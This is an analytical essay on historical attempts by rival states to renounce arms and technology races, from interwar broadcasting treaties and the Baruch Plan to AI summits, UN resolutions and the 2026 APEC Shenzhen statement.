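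### Moral disarmament and the radio

The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 set up a committee on hostile speech, but governments that allowed press freedom disliked the idea of policing the press. Germany left the conference and the League of Nations in October 1933, and the delegates never finished a treaty on arms or speech.

Poland then signed a separate non-aggression declaration with Germany in January 1934, and a month later the two governments agreed to use their influence over press and radio to promote good relations. German newspapers, which the Nazi government controlled, became friendlier towards Poland, while Germany went on rearming. Hitler renounced the declaration in April 1939 and invaded Poland in September, so the friendlier coverage had not been a reliable sign of Germany's intentions.

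The League of Nations completed one treaty on hostile speech, the 1936 convention on broadcasting in the cause of peace. Member countries of the convention promised to stop broadcasts that incited people in another member country to war or revolt, and to correct false reports that could damage international understanding. A government with a complaint could go to arbitration or to the international court in The Hague. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose propaganda worried the others most, stayed out. So did the United States, where private companies ran most radio stations. The convention came into force in April 1938, seventeen months before war broke out in Europe, and the court never heard a case under it.

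The Soviet Union ratified the convention in the early 1980s, around the same time that Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom withdrew. By then a ban on harmful broadcasts was most useful to governments that jammed foreign stations, as the Soviet government did.

### Bans on propaganda for war

In September 1947 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky asked the UN General Assembly to condemn warmongers, above all in the United States, Greece and Turkey, and to call on every state to make war propaganda a crime. Other delegations removed the names and the criminal penalties, which left a text each side could vote for because it thought the other was the propagandist. The Assembly adopted it unanimously in November as resolution 110 (II), which condemns propaganda "designed or likely" to provoke a threat to the peace, whichever country it comes from.

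The resolution called on governments to promote friendly relations within the limits of their constitutions, but nobody was assigned to check whether they did. The Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin the following June. In 1951 it made war propaganda a crime at home, while its engineers continued to build nuclear weapons.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1966, turned the idea into binding law. Article 20 states that "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." It also requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. More than 170 states have joined the covenant, but many democracies, including Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Nordic countries, entered reservations to this article, mostly to protect free speech.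 The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified. Neither of the two leading AI powers has therefore accepted a full obligation to ban even propaganda for war.

States report to the UN's Human Rights Committee, which can criticize them but cannot punish them. In 1983 the committee explained that Article 20 bans propaganda for aggression but leaves people free to advocate self-defence. Nearly every government describes its own wars as defensive, so much war propaganda can escape the ban. Russia accepted Article 20, and its criminal code forbids public calls for a war of aggression. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its courts jailed people for publicly opposing the invasion.

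None of these texts would apply to a minister who promised to win an AI race, because she would not be calling for war. A new treaty that covered her would face the same free-speech objections.

### The sentence Reagan and Gorbachev shared

Ronald Reagan had been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and Mikhail Gorbachev accepted that wording in their joint statement at Geneva in November 1985. The statement also contains a less famous promise that neither country would "seek to achieve military superiority". That promise is the closest precedent for states publicly renouncing any intention to race.

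The other nuclear powers took no part, and the statement had no means of enforcement. Reagan continued his missile defence programme, which Soviet leaders regarded as an attempt to gain superiority, and the next summit, at Reykjavik in 1986, ended without an agreement because of a dispute over it. But in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to monitor the process.

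Gorbachev had come to power wanting to spend less on weapons, and Reagan believed his own sentence. The statement probably recorded what the two men already thought and made it easier for each to defend the later treaty at home.

In January 2022 the governments of the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom jointly reaffirmed the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. In 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in the last treaty limiting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons. China continued to enlarge its arsenal. None of these actions strictly violated the statement, because no government used a nuclear weapon.

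The wording allows this because it concerns only fighting a nuclear war and leaves states free to build as many weapons as they like. A 2024 understanding between the United States and China is similarly narrow, covering only who decides to launch nuclear weapons. A statement about AI that condemned only its use to dominate other countries would leave every government free to build systems capable of this.

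### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a UN commission with a plan for international control of atomic energy. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the commission (Williams, 2005). The plan is the best-documented case of a government offering its rival a shared goal for a dangerous technology.

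Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of placing nuclear technology under international control to the physicist Niels Bohr. In 1944, before the first nuclear test, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open negotiations. In March 1946 a committee under the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its chief scientific adviser, produced a detailed plan. The committee thought inspection alone would not work, so it proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants across several countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

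President Truman chose Baruch to present the scheme, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch changed it considerably. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | The UN authority owns the mines and refineries | Private firms do much of the mining and refining, under inspection or licence | No international ownership |
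| American bombs | The United States hands them over in stages | The United States gives them up only after controls are in place | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Cheating | States rely mainly on openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

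The two governments could not agree on who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the Americans would have lost their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

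Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Critics such as Acheson and Wallace pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by war. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

In December 1946 ten of the commission's members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had thought Soviet industry too backward. The number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

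Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for enough separate reasons that removing one would have changed little. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

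Oppenheimer blamed the American approach as well. He thought the United States should have dealt directly with top Soviet leaders instead of relying on UN forums with no real diplomatic power, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). He called Baruch's plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement.

### How the bomb became a matter of national security

Baruch spoke of a choice between world peace and world destruction, yet his plan carefully protected an American advantage. He failed to achieve what scholars of international relations call "macrosecuritisation", which means getting states to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures.

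The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears asked in his dissertation why such attempts keep failing. He compared the effort to control atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. According to the abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, great powers can act together when their leaders see a threat to humanity. If leaders see a threat to the nation instead, they fear the rival more than the technology. Which view prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups that want a national response, and leaders' own beliefs.

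All three conditions were unfavourable in 1946. The war had just overturned the balance of power. American commanders wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that humanity was at stake.

Matthew Rendall, who later wrote with two colleagues about the dangers of an AI race, built on Sears's work in a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He wanted to explain why states built nuclear weapons and why the weapons still exist. His summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, presents the argument in two main steps.

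When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time nearly everyone recognised the danger, armies, alliances and defence policies depended on the weapons, so getting rid of them was difficult and expensive. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people understand what it will do.

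The second step explains why later leaders left the weapons in place. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but would make one far worse if it came. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8% and can reasonably hope to leave office without one. Over a century, the risk is about 63%. Each generation enjoys most of the benefits of deterrence and passes much of the danger on to the next, which faces the same choice.

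Rendall does not think the public makes this calculation deliberately. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues concluded in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a problem for the distant future that they could do nothing about, whereas unemployment and inflation were immediate problems.

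The argument about timing fits the record of 1946 well. The argument about deterrence better explains why states kept nuclear weapons than why the Baruch Plan failed, because in 1946 nobody could yet point to decades of nuclear peace. Neither argument shows that agreement about the danger would have been enough. Even if both governments had feared the bomb equally, they would still have had to decide whether the Soviet Union would give up its secrecy before or after the United States gave up its bombs.

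Rendall says only that the same logic may apply to AI. Nuclear danger accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. Rendall doubts that the work of making superintelligence do what its makers intend would ever be finished, or that a solution would last, although people often think of superintelligence as a danger humanity has to get through only once. He borrows an image from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Anyone who cares mostly about the near future will be tempted to climb one more rung.

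Timing may make AI a harder case than atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s, while companies around the world already depend on AI. That dependence makes AI difficult to give up, and governments have not yet agreed on how dangerous it is.

### The province of all mankind

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". Its members may not put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon. More than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. They can ask to visit one another's bases on the Moon, but the treaty does not provide for inspecting satellites.

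The ban on orbital weapons has lasted, as far as anyone knows. Both superpowers had said they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space, and the General Assembly welcomed those statements in 1963, four years before the treaty. The superpowers also gave up little by complying, because a warhead in orbit is harder to control than one on a missile in a silo and passes over its target only at certain times. When the Soviet Union did see a use for space, it tested a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and American officials decided that this did not break the treaty.

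The 1967 Outer Space Treaty reduced what a country could gain by winning the race to the Moon, because it barred countries from claiming territory there. The race continued, and the United States won it in July 1969. An AI agreement could likewise limit what the leading country may do with its advantage, even if it could not slow anyone down.

The Outer Space Treaty's phrase "the province of all mankind" has had less effect than its specific bans. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott argues that recent American language retreats from the treaty's cooperative spirit. He quotes Scott Pace, a senior space official in President Trump's first term, who said that outer space is "not a 'global commons'". Scott is right that the tone has changed, but Pace was not contradicting the treaty, which never uses the term "global commons". A government can accept "the province of all mankind" and still reject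 most of what other countries take it to mean, because the phrase is so vague.

States have found the bans harder to disown. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Putin evidently preferred to deny the plan rather than defend it. He replied that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space, although his diplomats then vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on them.

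### Apollo-Soyuz and the space station

President Kennedy proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition to the Moon in September 1963. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on such a mission without congressional consent. In 1972, with the race to the Moon over, the two governments agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz.

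An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. Engineers from both countries designed a docking mechanism in which either ship could take the active part, so neither country had to accept the passive role. They shared technical details and visited each other's centres, but the mission was a single event, and each country could continue its own programme without the other. The United States let the cooperation agreement lapse in 1982 in protest at martial law in Poland. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

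The International Space Station has lasted much longer. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills abroad. Russia agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India. Canada, Japan and a group of European states are also partners. Crews have lived on the station continuously since November 2000.

The partners in the International Space Station have kept working together mainly because they depend on each other. The station has relied mostly on its Russian section to stay in orbit and on its American section for much of its electricity. Between 2011 and 2020, American astronauts could reach it only on Russian spacecraft. The partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although Russian officials threatened more than once to leave. It is the best example of a common goal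 outlasting a serious political dispute, but it did not prevent the dispute, and neither country gave up a weapon for it.

China never became a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special permission. China launched the first part of its own station in 2021 and completed it the following year. It had been planning a station since 1992, so exclusion was not the only reason it built one, but exclusion gave Chinese leaders no reason to change course. American officials now talk about returning to the Moon before China does. Amodei's plan for pacing AI risks the same result because it begins with democracies and turns to China later. By the time China is invited, it may have built what it needs and have little reason to accept.

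### Whether the words came first

The agreements that lasted required something specific that others could observe. Other countries could see whether a spacecraft had docked, and they could easily recognise a missile. Each government was also better off taking part, either because the banned weapon was of little use or because its partners controlled equipment it needed. The agreements on speech lacked both advantages, since nobody could say exactly what counted as propaganda and a state lost nothing by ignoring them.

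In most of these cases, governments had chosen restraint before they put it into words. The superpowers had said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit before they signed the treaty, and Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted fewer missiles before they met. Putin's denial in 2024 suggests that the words can also have a smaller effect later. Once a rule is specific and well known, a government that breaks it has to hide or explain the breach, and rivals learn something from the explanation.

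Historians can establish what leaders wanted before they signed and what they did afterwards, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the 1985 joint statement. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the history of the Baruch Plan as a single observation that a different shock could have changed, so they learn more from individual decisions than from the outcome. Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because a quiet understanding that stopped two governments from insulting each other might have left no record.

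### Where AI differs

American and Soviet leaders controlled their own bombs and spacecraft, but private companies build most advanced AI. The United States had a milder version of this problem in 1936, when its government could not easily have taken responsibility for what private radio stations broadcast.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI also has no obvious finish line. Apollo-Soyuz became possible only after one side had reached the Moon and the other had lost its reason to hurry. Nuclear arsenals had a different stopping point, because once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security. Negotiators can therefore agree on a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little strategic value.

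Inspectors in the 1980s could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, but AI models are harder to check because an engineer can keep a copy. Nuclear inspection was also poor at first. Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling gradually let countries watch one another's programmes from a distance, which eased a decades-long deadlock. Researchers will have less time to develop ways of checking AI agreements if forecasts of rapid progress are even roughly right.

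Politicians in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and the shock helped make it official American policy, at least on paper, for the country to offer to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and its dangers are harder to picture.

Some of the differences are encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests conflict less completely. They are also more evenly matched. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, so any first step required a much larger sacrifice from one side than from the other. The United States and China both have advanced models and are probably only months apart, so they could take the same step at the same time.

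## How UN bodies and AI summits have handled race language

The United States and China have endorsed several of the same texts about AI, at summits, in the UN General Assembly and at a meeting of Pacific leaders in November 2026. These endorsements alone are weak evidence of what either government intends. Refusals, recorded votes and late changes to a draft are better evidence, because a government that objects usually has to show what it cares about.

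### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that AI should be developed and used "in a manner that is safe" and "for the good of all". The declaration does not mention a race or competition between countries. Its closest wording is a passing reference to "the acceleration of investment in technology", given as a reason to study the risks urgently.

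The declaration contains part of the argument for a common goal. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and described many of the risks as "inherently international in nature". They also wanted a shared scientific understanding of the dangers. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report for this purpose.

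No government at Bletchley promised to limit its AI development, so a signatory could still spend as much as it liked on overtaking the others. The signatories placed the main responsibility for testing on developers and accepted that national approaches might differ.

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", which made innovation and access goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight.

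This was the most specific aim any summit produced, since inspectors could test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The Chinese company Zhipu and fifteen other developers signed a separate set of commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

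### Paris and Vance's dissent

In February 2025 France hosted the third meeting and called it the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". About sixty countries and organisations endorsed a statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI "for People and the Planet". It covered access to technology, ethics, jobs, energy use and international governance. It addressed competition only between companies, because the signatories wanted to avoid a concentrated market. China and India signed, but the United States and the UK refused.

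A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American objection.

Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the United States was the leader in AI and intended to remain so, and that the most powerful systems would be built there with American-designed chips. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also warned other governments against accepting cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, saying that partnership with them was never worthwhile in the long run.

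Vance used race rhetoric in front of the people whom an international body would ask to give it up. But he was open to some cooperation. He wanted other countries to use American technology, and he called for international rules that would encourage AI development rather than strangle it. Foreign governments learned more from his speech than they would have from an American signature, because they heard which terms Washington would accept.

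Some signatories also spoke of a race. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the same summit that "the AI race is far from being over" and that global leadership could still be won. She was encouraging Europeans to invest. Nobody at the summit treated her words as inconsistent with the statement the EU had endorsed, and they were not, since it contains nothing about how leaders should describe AI.

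### New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 under a Sanskrit motto meaning the welfare and happiness of all. The summit's declaration focused on sharing the benefits of AI through wider access to computing resources, training, scientific cooperation and trustworthy systems, all on a voluntary basis. Around ninety countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States, China and the UK.

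The American government still opposed international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led its delegation and told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. President Trump's administration had refused the Paris statement a year earlier, so the difference was probably in the text. A declaration about spreading AI suits a government that wants to export it, and requires less of the leading country than one about governing it.

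The New Delhi summit therefore produced a text that both leading powers endorsed, which the Paris summit could not do, but only with a goal that each power can pursue alone.

### The General Assembly

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI governance. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems to help countries meet the UN's development goals. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and neither describes AI as a race between states.

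The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions within four months, which shows that their diplomats could still negotiate about AI during a dispute over chips. But both resolutions exclude military uses, and neither required the two countries to delay a model or admit an inspector. The Chinese resolution calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats could quote that passage against American export controls, and the Americans could accept it because it did not oblige them to lift any.

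The Assembly has been willing to mention an arms race when discussing weapons. In December 2023 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that expresses concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race". The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The resolution warns against racing but leaves governments free to talk about winning. It also shows that diplomats can write about a race if they are willing to lose unanimity.

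The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, an agreement on reforming international cooperation, is broader. In it, governments aimed for an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure digital future for all" and promised to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". Russia tried to add an amendment to the pact against UN interference in domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote, although Russia and Argentina distanced themselves from it. The compact's most practical result for AI was a commitment to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue.

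### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly settled how the two new bodies would work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Its task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military, without testing models itself, and to publish an annual summary. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it informs governments without telling them what to do.

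The Secretary-General proposed the panel's first forty members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two of its members are American and two are Chinese.

The panel's members could check some claims about who is ahead by comparing published test results. However, their mandate does not require them to compare countries, and they would have to agree that the comparison was worth the political trouble.

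The panel's reports would also work slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that China lags by less than the year between reports, so an accurate figure could be out of date before the next report replaced it. The panel has no right to examine unreleased models, and it cannot assess the military systems that make a rival's lead frightening. Its reports would be more useful for correcting beliefs that change slowly, perhaps including the common American belief that China is ahead.

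The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can compare policies and discuss cooperation. It does not rule on questions of fact. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The rules limit it to two days a year, and five-minute speeches from every UN member state would alone take about sixteen hours.

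The Assembly arranged for the panel to present its annual report at the dialogue, which left the new members less than five months to prepare for Geneva. The session's formal product is a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate a declaration, so none had to accept or refuse a sentence about racing. That makes it easier for a sceptical government to attend, but it also leaves no record of which governments signed or refused.

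A delegate to the dialogue could use the panel's findings to question another government's boast. The panel and the dialogue would then come close to providing the fact-finding and review described earlier. But the dialogue has no procedure for settling who is right, and a government that rejects the panel can ignore both bodies.

### China's proposals

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls for AI that puts people first, an equal right for every country to develop and use the technology, whatever its size or political system, and caution from the major powers with military AI. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains.

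In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The White House had published *Winning the Race* three days earlier, so foreign governments could compare the two approaches.

Supporters can point out that these proposals offer something many countries want. A government without advanced chips or large laboratories gains little from a summit on the dangers of systems it cannot build, but it could use training, open models and a seat in the bodies that write the rules. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美科技競爭 陸APEC高官會主席：AI不應成為特定國家獨有* (2026) that Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials in 2026, said AI should benefit all humanity and not belong exclusively to particular groups or countries. He described innovation-led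 growth as the shared goal but conceded that economies might take different paths to it.

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage, which sets a precedent for renouncing the intention to race. The request resembles Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 promise not to seek military superiority, and compliance would be just as hard to verify.

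Sceptics see the same proposals as tools of competition. The passages about exclusive groups and supply chains describe American alliances and chip controls without naming them. A headquarters in Shanghai would give Chinese officials influence over who attends and what they discuss, and poorer countries that trained on Chinese models might keep buying from Chinese companies. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group interpreted a speech Xi gave to business leaders in November 2026 this way. He thought China wanted to look like a technology partner, "in contrast to Washington's more restrictive approach" (quoted in Associated Press, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*, 2026).

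Both views can be right, because a country can serve its own interests by offering others something useful. The United States does this too when it promotes American AI abroad. The aid, training and open models in the Chinese proposals would not require China to give up anything it would otherwise keep, so they are weak evidence of a common goal. Beijing would provide stronger evidence if it let the new organisation inspect Chinese computing clusters or observe tests of unreleased Chinese models, and invited Americans to take part.

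### How the word "AI" disappeared in Shenzhen

In 2025 the leaders of APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, adopted a five-year AI Initiative. APEC's 21 members include the United States, China and Russia, and its decisions are voluntary and require consensus. In the first sentence of the version APEC published, the leaders recognised AI's "potential to fundamentally reshape economies worldwide".

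China chaired APEC in 2026 and wanted to go further. In July, ministers still used the term in the title of APEC's 2026 *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement*. In August, APEC (2026) reported from Dalian that China had proposed an outcome on AI and the digital economy for the leaders' summit. On 16 November, at the final meeting of senior officials, China presented a draft statement on how AI and the digital economy could improve human well-being. *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026), from the Egyptian news site صدى البلد, reported that the draft covered both wider use and the risks of unsafe development.

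Three days later the leaders adopted a statement with a different title, which APEC (2026) published as "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity". In its paragraphs on technology and jobs, "AI" appears only in the name of the 2025 initiative. The same is true of the leaders' main text, the *Shenzhen Outlook*. In the version from APEC (2026), the leaders commend the forum's work on "digital and emerging technologies including the APEC AI Initiative" and support "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches". They treat competition as good and want a "competitive, resilient and secure innovation ecosystem". The passages on technology contain nothing about a race between countries.

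A dispute about names is part of the explanation. President Trump had suggested in September calling AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), he said the word "artificial" could make the technology seem unreal. In Shenzhen, Taiwan's delegation told reporters that the main disagreements on the eve of adoption concerned concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI", according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation warned against reducing this to a confrontation between the United States and China, and noted that APEC members negotiate until the last minute every year.

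"Digital and emerging technologies" was probably the phrase everyone could accept. It also covers online payments, so a leader who endorsed it agreed to very little about advanced AI.

The published versions may not match completely. In the English text, the leaders warn about the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". The Russian broadcaster Вести.ru's *Лидеры АТЭС призвали бороться с мошенничеством и злоупотреблениями ИИ* quotes the same passage as a warning about the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other new technologies", and a 聯合新聞網 summary taken from the Chinese state agency Xinhua also mentions AI there. Translators may have worked from an earlier draft, or officials may have chosen different terms for different readers. Either way, readers of the Russian and Chinese reports would think the leaders had agreed on something slightly more specific than the English wording.

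Chinese officials described the result generously. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported that Chen Xu said members had reached an important consensus on AI, two days before the leaders adopted the text. The United States had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips the day before he spoke. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history. The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026) listed AI governance among the summit's priorities.

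The text does not support that description. As the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color pointed out, the leaders merely praised the forum's efforts to advance its discussions, although AI regulation was among the subjects China had been expected to push hardest. Participants in the business meeting held alongside the summit had asked APEC for a "responsible, safe, controllable" system of AI governance, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Деловой саммит АТЭС призвал создать безопасную систему управления ИИ* (2026). The leaders' paragraphs on technology kept the word "responsible" but left out governance.

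All 21 APEC members joined the consensus, as Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) reported, even though Trump had used the summit to reject "globalist regulation" of AI. In *Shenzhen APEC* (2026), the former Indian ambassador Gurjit Singh concluded that the wording seemed to conceal the disagreement over AI instead of resolving it. He also doubted that a forum that could not agree on AI could reshape trade.

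He is probably right about the wording. Xi's own remarks to the leaders were not confrontational. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called the digital economy and AI engines of growth and asked for an "open ecosystem for innovation". He offered $20 million for the forum's practical work, less than $1 million for each member. Governments reached a shared vocabulary in Shenzhen by removing the disputed word, which shows that they can avoid hostile language about AI in a joint text if they avoid saying much about AI.

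### Whether the shared aim became clearer

The table lists the main texts in order. "Stayed out" means a government refused, voted against or distanced itself from the text, or attended without signing.

| Text | Common aim | Race or competition between states? | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI that is "safe" and "for the good of all" | No | No country represented there |
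| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development | No race | Nobody forced a vote |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", with work on risk thresholds | No race | China, from the ministers' statement |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | AI capacity for developing countries | No race | Nobody forced a vote |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | AI governance "for the benefit of humanity" | No race | Russia and Argentina distanced themselves |
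| Paris, February 2025 | AI "for People and the Planet" | No race; concern about concentrated markets | The United States and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Welfare and happiness of all | No race | Neither leading power |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches" | No race; competitiveness as a benefit | Nobody, since APEC works by consensus |

The summits' shared aim became more specific between Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, then less specific. At Bletchley, governments identified the most advanced models as the source of particular dangers, and at Seoul, ministers began to describe what a dangerous model could do. Later summits focused on access, jobs, energy and growth. These aims are worthwhile, but none sets a limit that rival states could accuse each other of breaking.

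Support for the summit texts grew as their aim became vaguer. Twenty-nine governments and organisations endorsed the Bletchley text, about sixty the Paris statement and around ninety the New Delhi declaration. Part of this growth occurred because the later hosts invited more countries, and a country without frontier laboratories has good reason to care more about access than about thresholds. APEC's language on AI also became vaguer between its 2025 and 2026 texts. Both texts come from the same members, so comparing them is fairer than comparing an economic forum with a safety summit.

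The attempt to make the thresholds the stated aim of governments ended. Companies still wrote some of them into their own safety policies, and Bengio's team has continued to report on dangerous capabilities.

### What the signatories said at home

No summit asked its participants to stop promising victory in an AI race, so their speeches at home are not evidence of whether such a request would work. The speeches do suggest that talking about a shared aim was not enough by itself to change a government's language.

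Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, is the clearest case. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched a national AI plan and said that Britain must "move fast and take action to win the global race". Starmer was not going back on his own word, since the summit was held under Rishi Sunak, who belonged to a different party. But his statement suggests that the declaration had not set a rule against race language that a new government felt it had to justify breaking.

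President Yoon Suk Yeol, who led South Korea during the Seoul summit, set a goal four months later of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. In China, the Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan included seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. Both goals use race framing, the first by aiming for a ranking and the second by describing high ground to capture, although neither amounts to a plan for decisive superiority.

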